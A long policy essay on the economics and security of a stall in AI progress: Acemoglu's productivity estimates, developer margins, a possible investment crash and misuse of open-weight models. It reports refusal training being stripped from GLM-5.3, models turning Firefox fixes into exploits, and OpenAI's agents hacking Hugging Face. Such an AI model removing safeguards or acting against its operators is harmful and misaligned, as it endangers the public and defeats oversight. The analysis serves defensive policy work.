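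*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects mainly that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels. His formula counts only savings on existing tasks, so new products and jobs nobody could do before add nothing. A 2024 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, calls a gain of 0.71 percentage points plausible, compared with Acemoglu's 0.07 a year. If that means every year, it comes to 7.3% over a decade, or ten times his result. Savings alone would produce that gain only if AI affected all the exposed tasks and cut their cost by about 37%.

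The inputs are also old. The 20% comes from a 2023 study, and a stall now would leave firms with far more capable systems than existed then. His figure is therefore probably too low for a stall at the present level, and the third and fourth rows seem more likely to be right, provided firms reorganise, though executives' answers so far fit his top row best. The estimate also depends on how exposure is defined. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which uses the same framework, counts a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half of its activities, so it excludes a job at 40% entirely.

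### Jobs after a stall

In the top row, AI would remove the need for about one hour of work in 85 over ten years. Ordinary hiring, quitting and retirement would hide a change that small. In the fourth row, it would remove one hour in ten. A growing economy could absorb that overall, but occupations made up of the affected tasks would be harmed. In the last row, it would remove one hour in three, and avoiding mass unemployment would take a great deal of new demand or much shorter working weeks. These figures assume that output stays the same. People usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper, so actual job losses should be smaller.

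A stall would help workers decide what to retrain for. While models keep improving, someone who retrains for work that AI can't do may find two years later that it can. After a stall, the list of tasks that AI does badly would stop shrinking, and training colleges and employers could plan around it. But job losses would continue, because firms would still be learning to use the existing models.

So far, employers have made fewer job cuts than they expected. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents thought AI would shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. About half that share now report that it did, and 39% expect cuts in the coming year. Small firms have changed even less. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 84% of the AI users in a Goldman Sachs survey of small-business owners reported no change in staff numbers, 6% had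 cut jobs and 5% had added them. All the owners surveyed had been through the bank's training programme, so they aren't typical. Only 18% of the AI users had fully integrated it into their core operations, and the others may not have reached the point where it affects staffing.

### Who would still make money from models?

While frontier models keep improving, a developer can charge extra for having the best one. Once an open-weight model matches it, any company with suitable chips can offer the same abilities, and competition should push the price towards the cost of running the model. SemiAnalysis describes this worry about commoditisation in its August 2026 comparison of open and closed models: open models would only have to stay capable enough at a fraction of the cost for the frontier companies' margins to collapse.

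Suppose a developer sells $100 worth of answers that cost $30 to produce, for a gross profit of $70. If competition forces the price down to $33, the profit on the same usage is $3. Usage would have to grow about 23-fold to bring the profit back to $70.

Customers have already begun to switch to open models. Fireworks, which hosts them, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. A token from a small open model may do less work and earn far less than one from a frontier model, so the comparison is a better measure of volume than of lost revenue.

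SemiAnalysis is less pessimistic about the frontier companies than this suggests, because customers buy a product and not just a model. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on tests, users didn't find it better to work with, since Anthropic had put more effort into the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. SemiAnalysis' own staff still prefer Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3, though Kimi K3 may score higher on benchmarks. They say that Anthropic has built better products around its model and that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. Only the better products would protect Anthropic from an open model that really was as good.

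Even that protection could weaken. In SemiAnalysis' account, a frontier company jumps ahead at the start of each era of AI, then its rivals copy the advance and close the gap. In a stall, no new era would begin, so rivals would have years to copy the products as well. Coding agents make such copying easier. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own.

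Distribution is harder to copy. The analyst Benedict Evans, whom Landymore quotes, expects AI to change how advertising, search, software and social networks operate. A company that already owns one of those businesses can profit from AI without charging for the model. Banks and hospitals may also pay more for a supplier that keeps its service running and accepts liability for failures, though a company that hosts open models can offer the same terms.

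If chips are scarce, their owners can charge more than the chips cost to run, even when every model is equally good. But a stall could end the scarcity. In the first half of 2026, only 27% of Anthropic's compute spending went to paid use. If the company stopped trying to build better models and used all its existing chips to serve customers, it could handle 3.7 times as much paid use. Other developers could do the same, and the price of renting a chip would probably drop.

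A developer that stopped trying to build better models would also save the cost of ever larger training runs. It could then operate on much thinner margins, closer to an electricity company's than a technology company's. The business might be sound, but it would be worth far less than investors have paid.

### A crash and what would survive it

Yoshua Bengio thinks a stall is unlikely but warned that one could bring "a real [financial] crash". His reason, given in the Guardian interview that Landymore cites, was that many of the people putting trillions into AI expect advances to continue at about the current pace. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital goes further, arguing that only AGI could justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. Evans disagrees. He says nobody has to believe in AGI to think that generative AI is a big thing, and points out that the oil and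 gas industry spends some $600 billion every year. The four largest cloud companies alone have since passed that amount, with plans to spend about $730 billion in 2026.

Acemoglu's formula gives a rough way to judge between them. Suppose that what the four companies buy lasts five years and that investors want a 10% return. One year's spending must then earn

$$\$730\text{ billion} \times \frac{0.10}{1 - 1.10^{-5}} \approx \$193\text{ billion}$$

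a year for five years. If spending stayed at this level, five years' worth of equipment would be in use at any time, and it would have to earn about $960 billion a year on top of its running costs. That is four times the value of Acemoglu's 0.71% gain. It is a little less than the $1 trillion from the third row of the table, and about half of what the fourth row would bring.

This calculation is pessimistic in some ways, since buildings outlast chips, some of the spending has nothing to do with AI, and customers outside the United States pay too. But it also assumes that the owners keep the entire gain, which is optimistic because competition would pass much of it on to their customers. The spending could pay off without AGI, as Evans believes, but only if AI raises productivity several times more than Acemoglu expected and its owners keep a good part of the gain. Open models that matched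 the frontier would make it much harder for them to do so.

Many people with no direct stake in AI would share the losses. Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of the US stock market's gains in 2025, according to the AI100 panel, whose report Constantin summarises. The panel also finds that investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms, but that AI's economic effects don't yet show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. Lenders are exposed too, because the big cloud companies have borrowed heavily to build.

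Some of these bets also depend on each other. Nvidia pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to buy billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. If a stall hurt OpenAI, Nvidia could lose both a customer and part of its investment.

The drop in spending would also hurt. $730 billion is about 2.2% of US GDP, so halving it would remove demand worth about 1.1% of GDP. The direct effect on American output would be smaller, since many of the chips are imported and some of the data centres are abroad. Even so, it would be of the same order as the total gain Acemoglu expects from AI over ten years, though it might not last as long as a productivity gain because demand can recover.

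A stall might not cause a crash right away. Revenue could keep growing as more firms adopted AI, and for the first year or so nobody could be sure that progress had stopped. But share prices depend on what investors expect, so they could fall long before revenue did.

The data centres would still be there after a crash. Suppose one cost $10 billion to build and costs $0.5 billion a year to run, and lower prices cut its revenue to $1.5 billion a year. Its owners needed more than twice that revenue to earn their 10%. But a buyer who pays $3.8 billion for it can earn a 10% return over five years from the $1 billion a year left after running costs. The first investors lose $6.2 billion, and customers can still use all the computing power at the lower price.

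Models would last even longer than buildings, because weights don't wear out. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model when its developer goes bankrupt, and creditors would have good reason to sell a closed one to a buyer who would keep it running. The chips, however, would eventually fail or use too much electricity to compete with newer ones. Prices would then have to cover the cost of new chips again, though no longer the cost of developing a better model.

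The greater danger to AI's usefulness is that a crash would spread to the firms that use it. American factories gave each machine its own electric motor during a decade of high investment, when they could afford new buildings. If a stall in AI caused a credit crunch, firms might put off the retraining and redesign that most of the remaining gains depend on, no matter how cheap the models were.

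## Can societies defend against misuse of widely available models?

Open-weight models would remain available after a crash in AI investment, including to criminals. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 200 companies in defence of such models, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". If progress stalled, attackers would at least stop getting better models. How much that helps depends on the kind of attack, because defenders can patch a browser much faster than they can produce a vaccine.

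### Safeguards on a downloaded model

Nobody monitors how people use a downloaded model, so the main safeguard against misuse is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A user can remove those refusals with far less compute than the original training took, because the knowledge is still in the weights. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic weakened the refusals of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 and that the model could still perform most of its normal tasks afterward.

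Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. One method simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model until they fail. Such defences have often failed against attacks only slightly different from the simulated ones. Another method removes dangerous material from the training text, so that the model has no hidden knowledge for retraining to restore. This method has resisted attacks better in tests, but a user can still give the model the missing documents to read.

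Filtering also suits biology better than hacking. Anthropic's security researchers say their model's hacking skills emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer could hardly filter out those abilities without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

In a July statement on open weights, Anthropic calls its recent research with AE Studio on "modular" training promising. Such methods are generally meant to confine risky knowledge to one part of the network, which the developer can leave out of the published file. Nobody has yet shown that any safeguard holds against a skilled attacker with plenty of time, and a plateau would give attackers years to work on the same file. Better safeguards in new models also don't affect weights already in circulation.

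### What remains of the leaders' advantage

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown give a reason for some optimism. As training gets cheaper, more people can afford a model of a given quality (the access effect), but everyone gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The developers with the largest budgets therefore stay ahead and usually discover dangerous abilities first. They can warn others and use their better models to find weaknesses before attackers have a model good enough to exploit them.

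If progress stalls, the leaders could lose their advantage in model quality within a year. Pilz and colleagues argue that leaders could still defend others by using their larger supply of chips to run more copies of a model, or faster ones. More computation can partly substitute for a better model. In the Lyptus Research study of hacking, giving one model five times as many tokens more than tripled the length of task it could manage.

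But an attacker can concentrate on a single target. If defenders have 1,000 times an attacker's compute but must protect 10,000 separate systems, each system gets a tenth of what the attacker can direct at it. Shared software is much easier to defend, because one fix to a browser protects everyone who installs it. Some defences also need legal permission. A defensive AI might have to act inside sensitive networks without waiting for human approval, or read private messages to detect manipulation, and both create new risks.

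A stall would also make theft more attractive, because a stolen model would no longer go out of date within months. Companies that kept their strongest models private would have to guard the same files for years.

### Time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a frontier model gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. She argues that governments can't keep an ability out of circulation indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. But they can use the buffer to prepare, for example by helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, stockpiling protective equipment or building the capacity to make new vaccines quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly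 argues for reducing the harm that results from a given level of access to an ability, as well as limiting access.

The delay before open models catch up with the frontier is short compared with the time such defences take to build. As an invented example, suppose frontier models gain one new dangerous ability a year, each ability reaches open models six months later, and defences against it are ready three years after it first appears. Society is then exposed to each ability for two and a half years, and to two or three at any time. If the frontier stalls, no new ones appear, and the last exposure ends within three years. A stall would therefore help most where defence is slow but possible.

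The threat wouldn't stay completely fixed even if capabilities leveled off. Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Falling prices would have a similar effect, since attackers could make more attempts or let each one run for longer.

### Software can be repaired

Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. The two tests are too different to rank the models, but anyone can now download a model with this kind of skill.

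In the same study, a similar attempt on Chrome failed even though Epoch spent about $100,000 on it, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report. The report adds that before Epoch published the study, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed a previously unknown flaw that the attacks relied on.

Mozilla is also changing how it releases fixes. Attackers often have to break through several layers of protection, so Mozilla plans to release the fixes for different layers at different times and give away fewer clues at once (Thomas, *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*). Misuse of open tools has begun outside the laboratory. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated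 attack on Taiwan's government.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, from April, argues that defenders can win in the end. Attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months looking for a single flaw, while defenders couldn't look everywhere. Mozilla ran an early version of Mythos Preview on its code and then fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release. It says it has found no kind of flaw that people can discover and the model can't. If finding flaws is cheap, a software maker can find them before attackers do.

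A simple equation shows why a stall would strengthen this argument. Let $R$ be the number of flaws that the best model can find, $a$ the number that new code adds each month and $f$ the rate at which developers fix them:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = a - fR$$

$R$ settles at $a/f$. With 1,000 initial flaws, 10 new ones a month and a fixing rate of 20% a month, about 140 remain after a year, and eventually 50. While frontier models keep improving, each better model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, so $R$ keeps jumping back up. In a stall those jumps would stop. Products that nobody maintains, such as many old routers, would not benefit, because their $f$ is zero and their flaws are never fixed.

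The transition may be rough because a fix protects only those who install it. Epoch AI (2026) counts about 1,550 serious flaws that major organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) notes that Microsoft fixed about 970 flaws in September, up from 570 in July.

The average number of published flaws still open on a computer is the number of fixes released per month multiplied by the delay in months before the user installs them. With 70% more fixes, users would have to install them in about 40% less time to stay as safe as before. If AI capabilities level off, the number of new fixes should fall once developers have worked through the backlog. Anthropic expects a similar outcome, because earlier automated tools for finding flaws helped attackers too but ended up mainly helping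 defenders.

### Harms that need only one success

Biological attacks could be much harder to defend against. Anthropic worries that a capable enough model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing a defence would take years even in the best case. Giving defenders a better model may not close that gap, because a vaccine also needs clinical trials and factories. Pilz and colleagues likewise doubt that a very capable model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

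There is little direct evidence of how much AI helps an amateur in a real laboratory. In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks, some with help from mid-2025 models and the others with only the internet. The AI group was not significantly more likely to complete the whole series, though it did somewhat better on several individual tasks. So few people in either group finished everything that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect.

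Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had warned, based on its own biology evaluations, that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The trial suggests that such evaluations can overstate what people manage to do by hand, but it provides little evidence about the stronger models of 2026. If progress stalled, researchers could run a larger trial on models that would still be current when the results came out.

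Even a small chance of success adds up over time. If attackers make $n$ independent attempts and each has a chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The table assumes ten serious attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success at first. These figures are illustrations, not estimates.

| Yearly fall in the chance per attempt | Risk in the first year | Risk in the tenth year | Risk over ten years |
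|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 63% |
| 20% | 10% | 1.3% | 36% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.02% | 18% |

The first row shows a stall alone, where neither attackers' models nor anyone's protection improves. The other rows require defences that improve every year. Even in the last row, more than half of the ten-year risk falls in the first year, and defences that arrive later can't remove it. If falling prices doubled the number of attempts each year, halving the chance per attempt each year would only keep the yearly risk about constant.

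### Loss of control

AI systems can also cause harm by acting against the wishes of the people who run them. Toner says her argument doesn't cover this danger, because people have no experience of living with machines more capable than themselves. A stall below that level would put off the problem. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, could then study the same models for years. At present, a developer may replace a model before researchers understand its faults.

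OpenAI was able to pause its agents after they hacked Hugging Face in July, and to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because it controlled the weights. If an open-weight agent had the same faults, its developer could publish a corrected version but couldn't make anyone switch, so faulty copies could stay in use. At today's level of capability, those copies would be more likely to cause repeated incidents than a permanent loss of control, since agents still fail at many long tasks and need somebody's servers to run on. These limits would be less reassuring if progress stalled at a higher level.

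Pilz and colleagues raise a further problem. Suppose the leading developers build a model, find that they can't control it and decide not to deploy it. As training gets cheaper, more developers can build a similar model, and one of them may be less careful. A joint pause works best while few developers can build the dangerous model. A stall at the frontier gives governments time to organise a pause, but it also increases the number of developers who would have to agree.

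### Training-compute thresholds

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Such a rule is easy to apply before anyone has tested the model, and it works best when the largest training runs produce the most dangerous abilities.

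Trying to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading would work badly in a stall, as Toner's distinction between two kinds of target shows. A "frontier target" is the most capable systems at any given time, which take enormous amounts of compute. A "fixed-capability target" is a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, and the compute needed for it keeps falling. In a stall, the frontier becomes a fixed-capability target, so the compute needed to reach it would fall too.

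Kimi K2.5, trained with $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, is below the EU's threshold, although it scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index. The EU can also designate individual models below the threshold. Suppose the frontier stalled at a level that had taken $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to reach, as much as Grok 4 used. If the number of operations needed to reach that level fell threefold a year, developers could do so without crossing the EU's threshold after about three and a half years. If it fell 16-fold a year, they could do so in less than a year and a half.

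Lowering the threshold at the slower of these rates would bring it to about $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations after five years. That is roughly a fourteenth of the compute used to train Chinchilla, a 2022 model, so the rule would cover a huge number of harmless models.

Export controls on chips can similarly restrict who builds a giant computing cluster, but not who runs a downloaded model on a few graphics cards. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work at the right chokepoints. The US tightened one of these on 16 November by restricting remote access to advanced American chips, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). This could slow Chinese developers' efforts to catch up if the most advanced models stop improving, but it can't recall models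 that have already been released.

### Limits on release

Rules about release don't need to rely on counting operations, because a regulator can test what a model does. Tests are also more useful if progress stalls, because they don't go out of date every few months. But the tester has to retrain the model as an attacker would, and a decision to release can't be reversed once the weights are public. Every country with a capable developer would also have to take part, since a single release makes the model available everywhere.

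Delaying the release of a model's weights is easier than banning it permanently. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is long enough to fix some software flaws but far too short to replace old equipment in hospitals. Toner supports such delays because they give societies more time to adapt.

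One objection to keeping a fixed ability out of circulation indefinitely is that governments would have to watch more and more people with ever smaller computers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that controlling nuclear weapons has been enormously costly even though they depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for training frontier models, but the finished weights can be copied without any such constraint.

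### Protection at the point of harm

The remaining option is to make attacks fail whatever model the attacker uses. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can control certain laboratory equipment. Pilz and colleagues note that this could stop someone from making a dangerous pathogen even if the knowledge were widely available. Faster software updates and better disease monitoring also work regardless of the model. All these defenses protect against attackers who don't use AI too, and they remain as effective when training gets cheaper.

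Defences such as screening DNA orders and updating software need many organisations to act. One DNA supplier that doesn't screen its orders leaves a gap, and a hospital may lack the staff to install updates quickly. If AI progress stalls for several years, these defences are still the best use of money, because the other two policies mostly delay misuse. Delay is more valuable while frontier models keep improving, so testing before release deserves a higher priority then than it would in a plateau.

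### The American debate of 2026

The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to American frontier performance, made open weights a political issue in July. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that developers of closed models stand to benefit from more scrutiny of open ones. That week, the press also reported a renewed push within the Trump administration to ban Chinese models.

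The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* came out on 24 July. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first signatories, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). OpenAI and Google signed soon afterwards. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Anthropic became the most prominent holdout, according to Axios (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

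The letter argues that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, and that open models let many teams find and fix weaknesses. It adds that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The argument is fairly strong for software. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models with the strongest hacking skills, so an open model may be the best a small security team can get.

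The letter's argument is much weaker for biology, which it doesn't mention. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but waiting for demonstrated harm makes little sense when the first successful attack could start a pandemic.

In Anthropic's reply on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition, but that terrorists and criminals would ignore the ban.

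Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, so the company has a commercial interest in them, though the testing would apply to its own models too. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to work and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, which threaten it too.

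*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that on 4 August White House officials presented AI companies with a framework for testing models before release. The framework asks for voluntary testing of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption. The administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, so its coverage was uncertain, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

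The review exemption for open-weight models matters less while American ones are months behind the frontier, because defenders can learn about new abilities from closed models first. If progress stalls, an open model could match a closed one and still skip the review. Its developer could never withdraw it, so if only one of the two were tested, it should be the open one.

By November, officials were worrying more about dependence on China. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports a plan to make companies publicly disclose which Chinese models they use, but says the administration had not restricted the models.

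A report from two House committees recommends building up American open-weight models as an alternative to Chinese ones. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, agrees but finds the report vague about the security risks. He is more impressed by the precautions of DoorDash, a delivery company, which treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted. These precautions protect the company from a flawed model, but not other people from someone who misuses one.

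The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear what the new majority will do about AI. DNA screening and faster software updates would help against misuse of American and Chinese models alike, but neither the open letter nor Anthropic's statement asks Congress to pay for them.
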